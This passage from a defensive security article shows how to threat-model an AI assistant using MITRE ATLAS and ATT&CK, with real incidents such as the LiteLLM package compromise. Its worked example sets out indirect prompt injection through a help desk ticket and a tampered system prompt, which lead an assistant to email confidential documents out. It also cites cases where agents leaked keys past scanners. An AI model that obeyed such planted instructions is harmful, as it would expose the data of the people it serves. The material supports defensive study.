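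Asking a person to confirm each command would have given weaker protection. The one-click script switched the confirmation off, and the user of the poisoned skill approved the command because the address looked genuine. MITRE's February table still listed the mitigation for configuration changes as under investigation, so one of its three most common techniques had no recommended countermeasure. This evidence comes from four cases involving closely related software within ten days, which is enough to suggest where to look first but not to rank techniques for agents in general.

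#### Which techniques were new?

MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but doesn't mark which ones they are. It also says that all the techniques had already been demonstrated or used elsewhere, which seems to contradict "unique". If MITRE numbers new techniques in sequence, the seven probably include T0105 to T0108, which appear in the one-click and hijacked-agent cases. These four cover escaping to the host, exploiting a flaw to obtain credentials, exploiting a flaw to evade defences, and using an agent for command and control.

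The first three have long had counterparts in ATT&CK. They were new to ATLAS, and applying them to an agent was new, but a web security team would have recognised most of the one-click attack. The hijacked agent is the stronger example of an unfamiliar attack, because its command channel was an agent reading a to-do list, which looks much like the work people install such agents to do.

### The compromise of LiteLLM

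LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets an application use models from many providers, so a server running it may hold keys for several of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install packages. The attack was part of a larger campaign, which Datadog Security Labs traces through several earlier targets, including the security scanner Trivy. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* links the campaign to a group known as TeamPCP.

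LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in their release process. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the compromise of Trivy exposed an access token, and the malicious releases appeared afterward. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that the attackers seem to have bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the packages directly.

In both versions, malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that the second version also had a file that ran whenever any Python program started on the computer. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's.

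| Action | Component | Tactic | Catalogue | Would ordinary records show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A build or server installs the malicious version | AI gateway | Initial Access | ATT&CK | Yes: build log |
| The malware runs when Python starts | Host computer | Execution | ATT&CK | Yes: file and process logs |
| The malware searches for secrets | Host computer | Credential Access | ATT&CK | Partly: few teams log every file read |
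| The malware sends the secrets out | Network | Exfiltration | ATT&CK | Yes: network log |
| The malware spreads through Kubernetes | Cluster | Lateral Movement | ATT&CK | Yes: cluster audit log |
| The malware installs backdoors | Cluster and hosts | Persistence | ATT&CK | Yes: file and process logs |

Every action in the attack was conventional, but the AI setting still confused the first investigators. Staff at the AI company FutureSearch initially suspected that a coding agent was stuck in a loop. They identified the malware 27 minutes after they began investigating and published a warning 72 minutes after the first symptom.

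Sources disagree about the scale of the attack. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI, which runs the repository, reports more than 119,000 downloads and two hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figures are more convincing because FutureSearch's own timeline includes a fresh download of the malicious package at 11:58, well after the 40 minutes had passed if the times are in UTC. One company's automated builds can download the same package many times, so neither download figure is a count of victims.

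Whether a company was exposed depended largely on how it installed software. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version automatically. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image specified exact versions of the packages it needed. Specifying exact versions did not help in October. Despite the security measures introduced after March, the project's own release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, including to its container registries (LiteLLM, 2026).

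### AI-specific and conventional steps

| Case | Type | Actions | Filed under ATLAS | Filed under ATT&CK | Where the path crosses between AI and conventional steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot payment | Demonstration | 6 | 5 | 1 | Copilot's answer leads to a bank transfer |
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | 6 | 5 | 1 | Copilot's answer causes an image request |
| SesameOp | Real attack | 4 | 0 | 4 | It doesn't: the AI service only relays messages |
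| OpenClaw (four cases) | Demonstrations | 16 | 10 | 6 | A control panel or skill leads to the agent, and the agent to a command line |
| LiteLLM | Real attack | 6 | 0 | 6 | It doesn't: the malware never uses a model |
| Total | | 38 | 20 | 18 | |

Slightly more than half of the actions need ATLAS. All 20 that do are in the demonstrations, where they make up 71% of the 28 actions; the two real attacks have none. The exact proportions depend on how finely an analyst divides a path. MITRE lists 14 steps for the Copilot payment and one for SesameOp, so counting its steps would make AI-specific techniques look far more common.

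In other ATLAS cases, real attackers did use AI-specific techniques. One attacker inserted a prompt into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, instructing the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. Another published an email tool for AI agents under the name of the mail service Postmark, waited for organisations to adopt it and then released a version that secretly copied every message to the attacker. Prompt-based attacks may go unnoticed more often than other attacks because many of their steps leave no trace in the records companies usually keep.

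The crossings matter more to a defender than the ratio because investigating them requires records from two teams. In EchoLeak, the network log contains a request to a Teams address, and only Copilot's records could show why the employee's software made it. The one-click attack crossed in the other direction, from a browser to an agent's settings, and then back to the host computer. Someone reviewing only the agent's prompts would have found nothing wrong, and a browser team might not have known that the agent had safeguards that an attacker could switch off.

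### Which attacks become public

Most of the published record consists of researchers' demonstrations, which account for about 20 of the 27 most recently numbered case studies in the July 2026 ATLAS file. Researchers have reasons to publish, and they can document every prompt because they wrote it. Companies that suffer a real attack often have incomplete logs and good reasons to stay silent. As a result, the demonstrations provide the most detailed attack paths. The case study of SesameOp, a real intrusion, has no Initial Access step because Microsoft's account doesn't explain how the attackers got in.

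Well-known products are over-represented too. Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all appear among the recent cases, since outsiders can test them and a flaw in one attracts attention. An assistant built for a company's own staff is much less likely to appear, even if it has the same weakness, because fewer people are looking for it. ATLAS also leaves out some real attacks on AI infrastructure. The July file has no case study of the LiteLLM attack, although it took place four months earlier and affected software that many AI applications depend on.

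Successful attacks are also easier to publish than failed ones. ATLAS does include a failure, malware containing a prompt meant to stop AI-based scanners from reporting it. The prompt didn't work on the models that the security company Check Point tried. But there is no comparable record of how many emails like EchoLeak's a filter has stopped. A team can use the cases to see how an attack on its assistant might unfold and which logs it would need, but not to estimate how likely the attack is.

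## How does a team assess an AI component step by step?

Recorded cases describe attacks on other organisations' systems, so a team has to compare the catalogues with how its own assistant is built to find out which attacks could work against it. Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, repeats four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by security practitioners: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? ATLAS helps with the second, but Cheah warns that a taxonomy alone is insufficient. A team can use the seven steps in the table to answer the first two questions and prepare for the third.

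| Step | Input | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagrams, configuration files, access lists | List components, data flows and identities, and trace who can write to what the model reads | Component table |
| 2 | Component table, ATT&CK, ATLAS | Select techniques by platform label and put them in order by maturity | Candidate techniques, and dropped ones with reasons |
| 3 | Candidate techniques, component table | Attach each technique to a component and check its precondition | Technique table |
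| 4 | Technique table, recorded cases | Join techniques into sequences that end in harm | Attack paths |
| 5 | Attack paths, list of current controls | Mark shared steps and the effect of each control | Annotated paths |
| 6 | Annotated paths | Compare consequence and ease | Ranked paths |
| 7 | Ranked paths, dropped techniques | Decide which changes reopen the work | List of triggers, each with an owner |

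### The example system

The company and its assistant are invented, but the technique identifiers are real. Employees use the assistant to ask about IT, contracts and company policy. It can also open support tickets and send email.

An employee types a question into a web page. An API gateway, the entry point for requests to the company's internal services, checks the employee's login and passes the question to the assistant service, a program in a Kubernetes cluster. The service adds the system prompt and sends the text to a model server in the same cluster. The server runs a model the company downloaded from a public registry.

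The model can call three tools: a search of the retrieval store, a ticket tool and an email tool. The service runs all three under one machine identity, so the mail server and the retrieval store receive requests from the assistant's account, not from the account of the employee who asked. Every night a separate job copies new files from the company's shared drive, and recently closed support tickets, into the retrieval store.

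### Step 1: List the components and who can write to them

| Component | Identity and permissions | Who can change its contents or settings |
|---|---|---|
| API gateway | Checks each employee's own login | Platform team |
| Assistant service | Holds the token for the machine identity | Developers |
| Settings page | Administrators' accounts; controls the system prompt | Administrators |
| Model server | No access outside the cluster | Platform team |
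| Retrieval store | Lets the machine identity read every document | All employees, and anyone who emails the help desk |
| Ticketing system | Lets the machine identity open and update tickets | Help desk staff, and anyone who emails the help desk |
| Email tool | Sends to any address as the assistant | Developers |
| Cluster machines | Also run a public room-booking page | Platform team |

The last column takes the most work because the people who can write to a component may be several systems away, and a diagram of direct connections would not show them. Only the nightly job writes directly to the retrieval store, but that job copies closed tickets, and the ticketing system creates a ticket from any email to the help desk. The help desk accepts email from anyone, so a stranger without an account can put text in front of the model.

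The permissions column shows that the store holds salary files and draft contracts alongside the printer manuals, because somebody connected the whole shared drive to save time. The developers believed that the search returned only documents the employee was allowed to open, but the team logged in as a trainee, asked about pay and got a passage from a salary file. Claims like this one are worth testing because people tend to describe how a system was meant to work.

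The room-booking page isn't an AI component, but it runs on the same machines as the assistant. MITRE's advice on planning an AI red-team exercise, added to ATLAS in July 2026, recommends considering infrastructure, non-AI components and the points where people make decisions, as well as the model. A team that lists only the parts with "AI" in their names will leave out the room-booking page and the help desk mailbox.

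### Step 2: Select techniques and record why others were dropped

The assistant is generative and agentic and depends on conventional IT, so the team selects the platform labels for all three in ATLAS. This removes only 9 of the 178 entries in the July 2026 release. Eight concern attacks on models that classify or predict. The ninth is Web Session Cookie, which the team puts back because MITRE mislabeled its platform.

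Of the 170 remaining techniques, 45 belong only to Reconnaissance, Resource Development or AI Attack Staging. The company can't see most of this activity. A few, such as Active Scanning, do touch the company's systems, and the team leaves those to its existing network monitoring.

That still leaves 125 candidates, so the component table has to do most of the narrowing. The team drops techniques that need something the assistant doesn't have, and writes down what would bring each one back:

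| Dropped technique | Reason | Bring back if |
|---|---|---|
| Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) | The assistant can't open web pages | It gets a web search or browsing tool |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | It keeps nothing between conversations | Developers switch on memory |
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | The company doesn't train or adapt models | Somebody fine-tunes the model on old tickets |
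| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) | None of its tools can delete anything | A tool gains permission to delete |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | The company wrote all three tools | It connects a tool from another supplier |

"Not applicable" would be a much weaker reason than these, because nobody could tell a year later whether it had been true or still was.

Maturity helps a team decide which candidates to examine first, but it is a poor reason to drop any. Only 14 of the 125 candidates have the lowest label, "feasible", so removing them would save little time. One of the 14 is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), in which an attacker plants content in a data source that an agent's tool reads. MITRE notes that this technique can overlap with planting a prompt through a public-facing application, which is close to what a stranger could do through the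 help desk.

A stricter filter that kept only realized techniques would do more damage. It would remove indirect injection, the planted ticket, the poisoned store and the document search. The technique for sending data out by email would remain, and it would look like an isolated problem with the email tool.

The team already has an ATT&CK assessment of the cluster, the company's accounts and its public applications, so it only needs to check which of the techniques in that assessment now lead to the assistant. This takes less work because AI components inherit coverage from conventional threat models.

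### Step 3: Attach each technique to a component and a precondition

A precondition is something that must be true of the system for a technique to work. "The nightly job copies closed tickets without review" is a better precondition than "the retrieval store is vulnerable to poisoning" because someone can check it and change it, while the second only repeats the technique's name. If the precondition is false, the team moves the technique to the dropped list and records the false precondition as the reason.

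The table lists the 13 techniques used in the assistant's three main attack paths. The team chose the main identifiers by asking which logs would reveal each action, following the filing rule described earlier.

| Main identifier | Technique | Cross-reference | Component | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0093 | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | None | Ticketing system | Anyone can open a ticket by email |
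| AML.T0070 | RAG Poisoning | None | Retrieval store | The nightly job copies closed tickets without review |
| AML.T0051.001 | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | T1698 | Model | The model reads retrieved passages and instructions as one text |
| AML.T0085.000 | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | T1213 | Search tool | The machine identity can read every document |
| AML.T0086 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | ATT&CK's new technique for exfiltration by AI agents | Email tool | The tool accepts any address |
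| AML.T0081 | Modify AI Agent Configuration | None | Settings page | One administrator can change the system prompt alone |
| T1078 | Valid Accounts | AML.T0012 | Settings page | An old shared administrator account needs only a password |
| T1190 | Exploit Public-Facing Application | AML.T0049 | Room-booking page | The page has an unpatched flaw |
| T1611 | Escape to Host | AML.T0105 | Cluster machine | The room-booking container has excessive privileges |
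| T1552 | Unsecured Credentials | AML.T0083 | Assistant service | The assistant's token is in a readable file |
| T1550.001 | Application Access Token | AML.T0091.000 | Retrieval store | The store accepts the token from any program in the cluster |
| T1213 | Data from Information Repositories | AML.T0036 | Retrieval store | The machine identity can read every document |
| T1567 | Exfiltration Over Web Service | AML.T0025 | Cluster network | Programs in the cluster can reach outside storage services |

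Two of the rows require that the machine identity can read every document. In one, the attacker gets the assistant to search the store, and in the other, the attacker steals the assistant's token and reads the store directly. The two techniques produce different logs, but the same excessive permission makes both serious.

The table has no row for AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), although the assistant invokes tools in two of the paths. Those invocations are the search and the email, which are already in the table, so adding a row would count them twice.

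### Step 4: Join the techniques into attack paths

Two techniques can be joined when the first gives the attacker what the second requires. Working backwards is usually easier. The team starts with a harm, such as confidential documents leaving the company, and asks which techniques could cause it directly. It then asks what the attacker would need beforehand, and repeats this until it reaches something an outsider can already do.

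Recorded cases can suggest attack sequences to test. In one ATLAS case study, an attacker targeted MathGPT, an application that answered maths questions by having a model write Python code and then running it. The attacker asked for code that would display the server's settings, and the output included the key to the application's model account. When the team tries to fit this sequence to its own assistant, it fails at the third link because the assistant has no tool that runs code. The team adds the sequence to the dropped list with the note "bring back if the assistant can run code".

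#### Path A: the ticket that a cloud-only assessment would miss

1. A stranger emails the help desk about a supplier contract and hides an instruction in the message (AML.T0093).
2. Help desk staff answer the visible question and close the ticket. The nightly job copies it into the retrieval store (AML.T0070).
3. An employee asks the assistant about supplier contracts. The search returns the ticket, and the model follows the hidden instruction (AML.T0051.001).
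4. The assistant searches the store for draft contracts and prices (AML.T0085.000).
5. The assistant emails what it found to the stranger (AML.T0086).

A cloud team might well have listed theft from the retrieval store, but as an attack that requires a stolen credential. Here the assistant uses its own token from its usual place in the cluster, so every request looks valid.

Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a security company's collection of attack scenarios, describes a similar path in four steps. The attacker first gains the ability to change indexed content, for example through phishing, a compromised account or an external collaborator. At the invented company, the help desk makes this step unnecessary. If the team had copied Intrinsec's path unchanged, the attack would have looked harder than it is.

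#### Path B: the break-in that an AI-only assessment would miss

1. An attacker exploits a flaw in the public room-booking page (T1190).
2. The attacker breaks out of the page's container onto the machine that runs it (T1611).
3. The assistant service runs on the same machine, and the attacker reads its token from a file (T1552).
4. The attacker presents the token to the retrieval store (T1550.001).
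5. The attacker copies every document in the store (T1213).
6. The attacker uploads the copy to an outside storage service (T1567).

The attacker never sends a prompt, and the attack would work even if the model were switched off. An AI-only assessment would miss this path because of its scope, since a team that starts at the assistant's chat page and works outwards has no reason to look at a page for booking meeting rooms. ATLAS does have a counterpart for every step, although its entry for the last one is very general.

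#### Path C: from a stolen password to the agent's instructions

1. An attacker finds the password for an old shared administrator account and logs in to the settings page (T1078).
2. The attacker adds a line to the system prompt that tells the assistant to send a copy of any contract it retrieves to an outside address (AML.T0081).
3. An employee asks about a contract, and the assistant retrieves it (AML.T0085.000).
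4. The assistant answers the employee normally and emails the copy (AML.T0086).

This path crosses from ATT&CK to ATLAS after the first step. An identity team would see an administrator logging in, which happens every week. An AI team looking for prompt injection would find none, because the assistant is following its real system prompt.

Other paths are possible. For example, an employee could plant the same instruction in a file on the shared drive. That variant joins path A at the second step, so the team records it as another entrance to path A and doesn't write out the rest again. Otherwise, the number of paths would grow quickly. For larger systems with many branches, a diagram is easier to maintain than a list. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes a tool called Attack Flow for drawing incidents as connected steps.

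### Step 5: Mark chokepoints and existing controls

Paths A and C share their last two techniques, the search of the store (AML.T0085.000) and the email (AML.T0086). Both look like chokepoints, so the team should check whether the attacker could get round each one. If the company stops the email tool from writing to outside addresses, the assistant could still leak the contract by pasting it into the stranger's own ticket, because the ticketing system automatically sends each update to whoever opened the ticket. This variant also falls under AML.T0086, but a control on the email tool wouldn't stop it.

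The search is harder to avoid, because no document can leave until something has read it. Two of the three paths share AML.T0085.000. Path B doesn't contain it, but depends on the same permission under a different identifier. Counting identifiers would therefore miss what the precondition column shows, which is that all three paths depend on the machine identity's access to every document.

The team then checks what its current controls do to each path:

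| Existing control | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and request limit at the API gateway | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Filter for malicious prompts in employees' questions | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Mail filter for attachments marked confidential | Partial: misses pasted text | No effect | Partial: misses pasted text |
| Monthly patching of public applications | No effect | Partial: shortens the opportunity | No effect |
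| Second login factor for administrators | No effect | No effect | No effect: the old account is exempt |

The project team probably mentioned the gateway and the prompt filter first, but neither protects against any of the three attack paths. Both controls examine what employees type, while the attacker's text arrives through the help desk, the room-booking page or the settings page. They do still protect against strangers who try to use the assistant and employees who try to misuse it.

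### Step 6: Rank the paths

MITRE recommends setting priorities by likelihood and severity of impact. Few teams can estimate the likelihood of an attack on an assistant because there is too little public information about such attacks. A more modest substitute is to estimate how easy an attack would be, based on what the attacker would need to obtain and where they would need luck.

| Rank | Path | What the attacker needs | Ease | Consequence |
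|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | One email, and a guess about what employees will ask | High | High: any document, a few at a time |
| 2 | C | The password of a forgotten account | Medium | High: a continuing leak until somebody reads the system prompt |
| 3 | B | An unpatched flaw and a badly configured container | Low | Very high: the whole store at once |

Multiplying scores for ease and consequence would make these judgements look more precise than they are, so a written reason is more useful. Someone who most feared a single complete theft could reasonably put path B first. The order can also change suddenly, because path B becomes much easier once somebody publishes an exploit for the room-booking software.

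The third step of path A is the hardest to judge, because a model may obey a planted instruction on one occasion and ignore it on another. Cheah considers this a basic difficulty for threat modelling, which developed around software that behaves the same way each time. Srivastava and colleagues write that the share of attacks that succeed in one session may not be reproducible, so a benchmark needs many runs. One failed attempt by a tester is therefore weak evidence that path A is closed.

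Even a low success rate can be enough, because the ticket stays in the store and the model may follow its instruction each time a question retrieves it. Suppose the instruction works 5% of the time and 50 employees ask a relevant question. If the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Real attempts would not be independent, since the same model reads the same text each time, but repeated retrieval still makes the attack more likely to succeed than a single test suggests.

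### Step 7: Decide what triggers a new assessment

An assessment describes a system on one date. MITRE advises repeating red-team exercises when the system, its components, its intended use or its deployment environment changes, and when new threats appear. Srivastava and colleagues single out structural changes to the application. For the assistant, the team can tie each kind of change to the steps that it affects:

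| Trigger | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or wider permissions for an old one | All steps, starting with the dropped list |
| A new source for the retrieval store | Step 1 for that source, then any path it can enter |
| A new model or system prompt | The preconditions and ranking of steps that depend on the model's behaviour |
| A new release of ATT&CK or ATLAS | Step 2, for new and changed entries only |
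| A published attack on a similar system | Step 4, to see whether the sequence fits |

Adding a tool creates the most work because it can satisfy several previously unmet preconditions at once. If the assistant gains web browsing, the team has to reconsider Drive-by Compromise and any attack path that previously required a stranger to get text through the help desk.

ATLAS changes monthly, so the team needs a lighter routine for reviewing new releases. The July release added eight entries. Four describe attackers publishing poisoned models, datasets and tools, which is preparation that happens outside the company. Three concern poisoned tools, which the team ruled out because it wrote its own tools. The remaining entry, Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), applies. It covers tampering with the templates inside a model file that determine how software assembles the model's input.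 The company downloaded such a file, so the team adds a check that the template is the publisher's original.

ATT&CK's releases are less frequent but can be more disruptive. The April release split Defense Evasion, but ATLAS still lists AML.T0081 under that tactic. The team doesn't need to move the system prompt change in path C, because the attacker makes it to keep a lasting hold on the assistant and the team therefore files it under Persistence. The October release added the cross-reference to T1698, and a smaller update, 20.1, has already followed. Neither kind of change affects the assistant's safety.

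Each trigger needs an owner, preferably someone who would hear about the change anyway. For a model replacement, that would be the platform team, since the security team may not know about it. A fixed review date is also sensible, because permissions often grow without anyone announcing it.

### Two common errors

One error is to treat the matrix as a checklist. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, and it suggests ATLAS as a remedy. But a catalogue with 178 entries can easily become a checklist itself. For example, a team working down the Execution column might tick LLM Prompt Injection because there is a filter at the gateway. That filter examines only direct injection, so it doesn't cover the indirect injection in path A.

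A checklist also treats every entry as equally important and independent of the others. The three paths contain several problems that a reviewer could accept one at a time: a help desk that takes email from strangers, a search that ignores employees' permissions, and an email tool without a list of allowed addresses. The company has a reason for each, but they become dangerous when an attacker uses them in sequence, which a checklist doesn't show.

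The other error is to assess only the model and ignore the agent's permissions. The model is the unfamiliar part, so teams tend to spend their testing budget on it. If the developers halve the rate at which the model follows planted instructions, path A becomes less likely to succeed, but paths B and C don't change.

Now suppose the team leaves the model unchanged and restricts the search to documents that the employee making the request may read, as MITRE recommends for agents that act on behalf of a user. This doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it reduces the damage in all three paths. In paths A and C, the attacker can reach only the documents open to that employee. Path B also gives the attacker less if the store no longer accepts the assistant's token without an employee's authorisation.

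Intrinsec's collection of 36 cases suggests that a team that tests only the model will miss much of what gets reported. Six of the cases involve the abuse of tools or agents, another six are supply chain attacks, and four involve AI services or connectors with excessive permissions. Only one is a direct prompt injection, and only one involves a copied model. Intrinsec chose cases it considered outstanding and relevant, so the numbers don't measure how often each kind of attack occurs.

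### Bought and self-hosted systems

If the company had bought its assistant as a finished online service, it would not see the model or the training data, and usually not the complete system prompt or the machines. Intrinsec separates these cases with four deployment types: an assistant inside a bought service, a self-hosted chat system with a retrieval store, a system with tools, and a pipeline for developing models. The types overlap, since the invented assistant is self-hosted and has tools, and a bought assistant can have tools too.

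With a bought service, the customer mainly controls its settings, the data it connects and who has access. The seven steps still apply, but the evidence for them changes:

| Part of the assessment | Self-hosted assistant | Bought assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The team inspects containers, prompts and the model file | The team lists connected data, permissions and settings, and relies on the provider's documents for the rest |
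| Dropped techniques | "We don't have this component" | "The provider is responsible", with the evidence it supplied |
| Preconditions | The team checks them | The team checks its own side and assumes the worst about the rest, or asks |
| Existing controls | The team can test and change them | The team can test some from outside, if the contract allows it |
| Model changes | The company chooses the date | The provider may choose it |

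Most of the risk in the three paths would remain after the purchase. Path A would remain because it needs only a store that strangers can write to and a tool that can send data out. EchoLeak followed much the same course in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Intrinsec describes another example, GeminiJack, in which researchers at Noma Security planted instructions in shared documents, calendar invitations or emails that Google's Gemini Enterprise later retrieved. Path C would also remain, because the customer still has administrators and settings. The first half of Path B would no longer be possible, because the room-booking page would no longer share a machine with the assistant. The second half would still be possible if the service reaches the company's documents with a token that somebody could steal from the customer or the provider.

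Intrinsec's summary table could mislead a customer because it applies poisoning of the retrieval store (AML.T0070) to self-hosted systems and development pipelines, but not to bought assistants. The Copilot cases show that a bought assistant can index a stranger's email and act on it later. Intrinsec's scenario for indirect injection includes bought services, so the omission probably reflects how it divided the scenarios. A customer who used the table to exclude AML.T0070 would miss the second step of path A.

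The customer cannot assess how the provider built and protects the model. The team therefore lists training data poisoning and model tampering with the provider named as responsible, and notes what evidence the provider has given. One useful document is an AI bill of materials, which MITRE describes as a full list of the artifacts and resources used to build the AI. If the provider has given no evidence that it handles these threats, the team records this as an assumption.

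A company that downloads a finished model and hosts it usually knows no more about the training data than a customer who rents one, even though it has the model's parameters. It can compare the file's checksum with the publisher's to detect changes made in transit, but the checksum of a model poisoned during training would still match. The company also takes on the work of protecting the file, the server and the cluster.

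Many companies are in between. They have their own application and retrieval store but rent the model through an API. Almost everything in the worked example still applies to them, except the model server. They should pay particular attention to the trigger for a new model, because a provider's update can change how often the third step of path A succeeds even if the company's own code, permissions and logs stay the same. If the contract requires notice of model changes, or lets the company stay on a fixed version for a time, the team can repeat its tests before employees use the new model.

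## How do the results become detections, tests and controls?

A ranked attack path improves security only when someone uses it to write an alert, run a test or change a permission. ATT&CK supplies much of the material for the conventional steps in a path, but a team has to write more of its own for the AI-specific steps.

### From a technique to an alert

Until October 2025, each ATT&CK technique came with a short text on how to detect it. In version 18, MITRE replaced these texts with two kinds of separate, linked entries, described in *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (Kovacs, 2025). A *detection strategy* is a high-level approach to detecting a particular technique, and an *analytic* is the detection logic for one platform. Analytics draw on *data components*, which are ATT&CK's categories of record, such as Process Creation (a program starts) or Logon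 Session Creation (somebody logs in).

For version 20, MITRE counts 703 detection strategies, 1,770 analytics and 106 data components in the Enterprise part. Enterprise has 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so nearly all of them should have a strategy, with an average of two or three analytics per strategy. A team that wants to detect someone breaking out of a container can adapt MITRE's detection logic to its own logs.

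ATLAS doesn't appear to have an equivalent of ATT&CK's detection strategies. The nearest thing in its July 2026 file is a mitigation, AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024), which MITRE links to 18 techniques with one sentence of advice for each. For data theft through an agent's tools (AML.T0086), MITRE advises logging tool invocations to detect malicious calls, but it doesn't explain how to tell a malicious call from a normal one, which is the hard part. MITRE doesn't link the mitigation to RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) or Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081), although both leave records worth keeping. ATT&CK's entry for indirect prompt injection, T1698, probably has a detection strategy, so the cross-reference in the team's table is worth following.

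The team can borrow ATT&CK's structure for its own detections. In path A of the worked example, a stranger's help desk ticket causes the assistant to email a contract out of the company. A detection for it could look like this:

- **Strategy:** find cases where text from an outsider determines where the assistant sends data.
- **Analytic for the assistant's log:** raise an alert when the assistant emails an address that appears in a retrieved passage but not in the employee's question.
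- **Analytic for the mail server's log:** raise an alert when the assistant's account writes to an outside address for the first time.

The analytic for the assistant's log doesn't have to judge whether a passage sounds malicious, so the attacker gains little by rewording the instruction. It will raise false alarms, such as when an employee asks the assistant to reply to a supplier and the supplier's address is in the ticket. It will also miss the variant in which the assistant pastes the contract into the stranger's ticket. Detecting that variant requires an analytic for the ticket tool.

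The other two paths need different comparisons. In path B, the attacker reads the retrieval store with a stolen token, so the store's log contains requests that match no question in the assistant's log. In path C, the attacker edits the system prompt, and an alert on any edit without an approved change request would catch it.

An ATLAS case study shows why logs of actions can be more useful than scans of output. Researchers planted text on GitHub that led Anthropic's Claude Code Action, an agent for software projects, to read an API key from its own environment. The agent printed the key without its usual prefix, so GitHub's scanner for leaked keys missed it. A log of tool calls would have recorded the agent opening a file containing its own credentials, no matter how it altered the text afterwards.

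### The records an AI component must produce

MITRE recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs. For agents, it adds the intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. For the example assistant, that means roughly the following:

| Record | What to store | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | Question, answer, and the versions of the model and system prompt | Whether the employee asked for an email |
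| Retrieved text | Each passage, its document and the author of the original | That a stranger's ticket was in the model's input |
| Tool calls | The tool, its arguments and the result | The recipient, and the text the assistant sent |
| Identity | The machine identity, and the employee it was acting for | Whose permissions should have applied |
| Configuration changes | Old and new settings, and who changed them | The line an attacker added to the system prompt |
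| Memory changes | Each write, its source and the previous version | Nothing yet, since the assistant has no memory |
| Filter decisions | What a filter examined, blocked or allowed | Whether any filter examined the ticket |

All these records need a shared request number. Without one, an analyst may find the ticket in one log and the email in another but have no proof they are connected. Matching them by time works poorly when many employees use the assistant at once.

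If the developers later switch on memory, MITRE advises watching for unusually frequent updates and for repeated updates that the agent writes itself. It also recommends keeping known good versions so that the team can restore one after an attack.

Even with complete records, a security team may not be able to tell whether an email was an attack, because the assistant also sends legitimate emails. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has studied such ambiguous techniques and produced minimum telemetry requirements and a confidence score to help teams choose log sources that will not generate too many false alarms.

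A company that buys its assistant depends on the provider for most of these records. In another ATLAS case study, researchers got ChatGPT to leak information from a connected mailbox by opening a series of web addresses that encoded the data one character at a time. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's network logs would not have contained them. Before signing a contract, a customer should find out which records the provider supplies, how quickly it supplies them and how long it keeps them.

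#### Privacy and cost

A complete log contains everything employees asked and everything the store returned, including passages from salary files, so it copies some of the company's most sensitive text to a place where the original permissions no longer apply. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE report on security controls for AI systems, also counts the metadata as a threat. The times, sizes and network addresses of requests can reveal how people work, and it is hard to assess what somebody could learn by combining the logs of several components.

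One compromise is to keep tool calls, identities and document numbers for a year, but to keep the full text for only 30 days and let fewer people read it. But a planted ticket can go unused for weeks, and if someone has edited or deleted it before the investigation, investigators can't tell from the document number what the model read.

Log storage is a smaller problem for a simple assistant than for an agent that works in many steps. If 2,000 employees each ask ten questions a day, and each question comes with 15 kilobytes of text, the log grows by only 300 megabytes a day. An agent that takes 30 steps per question and sends the model the whole text at every step would produce about 9 gigabytes a day. Storing each passage once and referring to it by number removes most of the repetition.

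Analysts' time may well cost more. An analytic that falsely flags 0.1% of 20,000 daily questions produces 20 alerts a day.

### Links that already exist: D3FEND and Elastic's rules

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, connects attacks with defences through *digital artifacts*, such as files, emails and network traffic. If an attack technique produces network traffic and a defensive technique analyses network traffic, D3FEND infers that the defence may be relevant. Software can then suggest defences automatically. MITRE's *D3FEND Resources* lists a tool that finds ATT&CK techniques in a text and recommends potential countermeasures.

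D3FEND also has pages for ATLAS techniques. MITRE had attached no artifacts to the page for indirect prompt injection in August 2026, and the page still had none in late October. The page for the parent technique, MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, has none either. D3FEND infers links between attacks and defences from the artifacts they share, so a program that looks up the technique will get an empty list. The list is empty because nobody has yet described the technique in D3FEND's terms, but a dashboard might present it as "no countermeasures available".

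The gap may be hard to fill because a planted instruction has no characteristic form. It can be in an email, a web page or an image, and the file around it may be normal. In the meantime, a team can look up the ordinary objects that each step of a path touches. Path A involves an incoming email, a database query and an outgoing email, which conventional defences can examine. This helps with the steps before and after the injection, but not with the step where the model follows the instruction.

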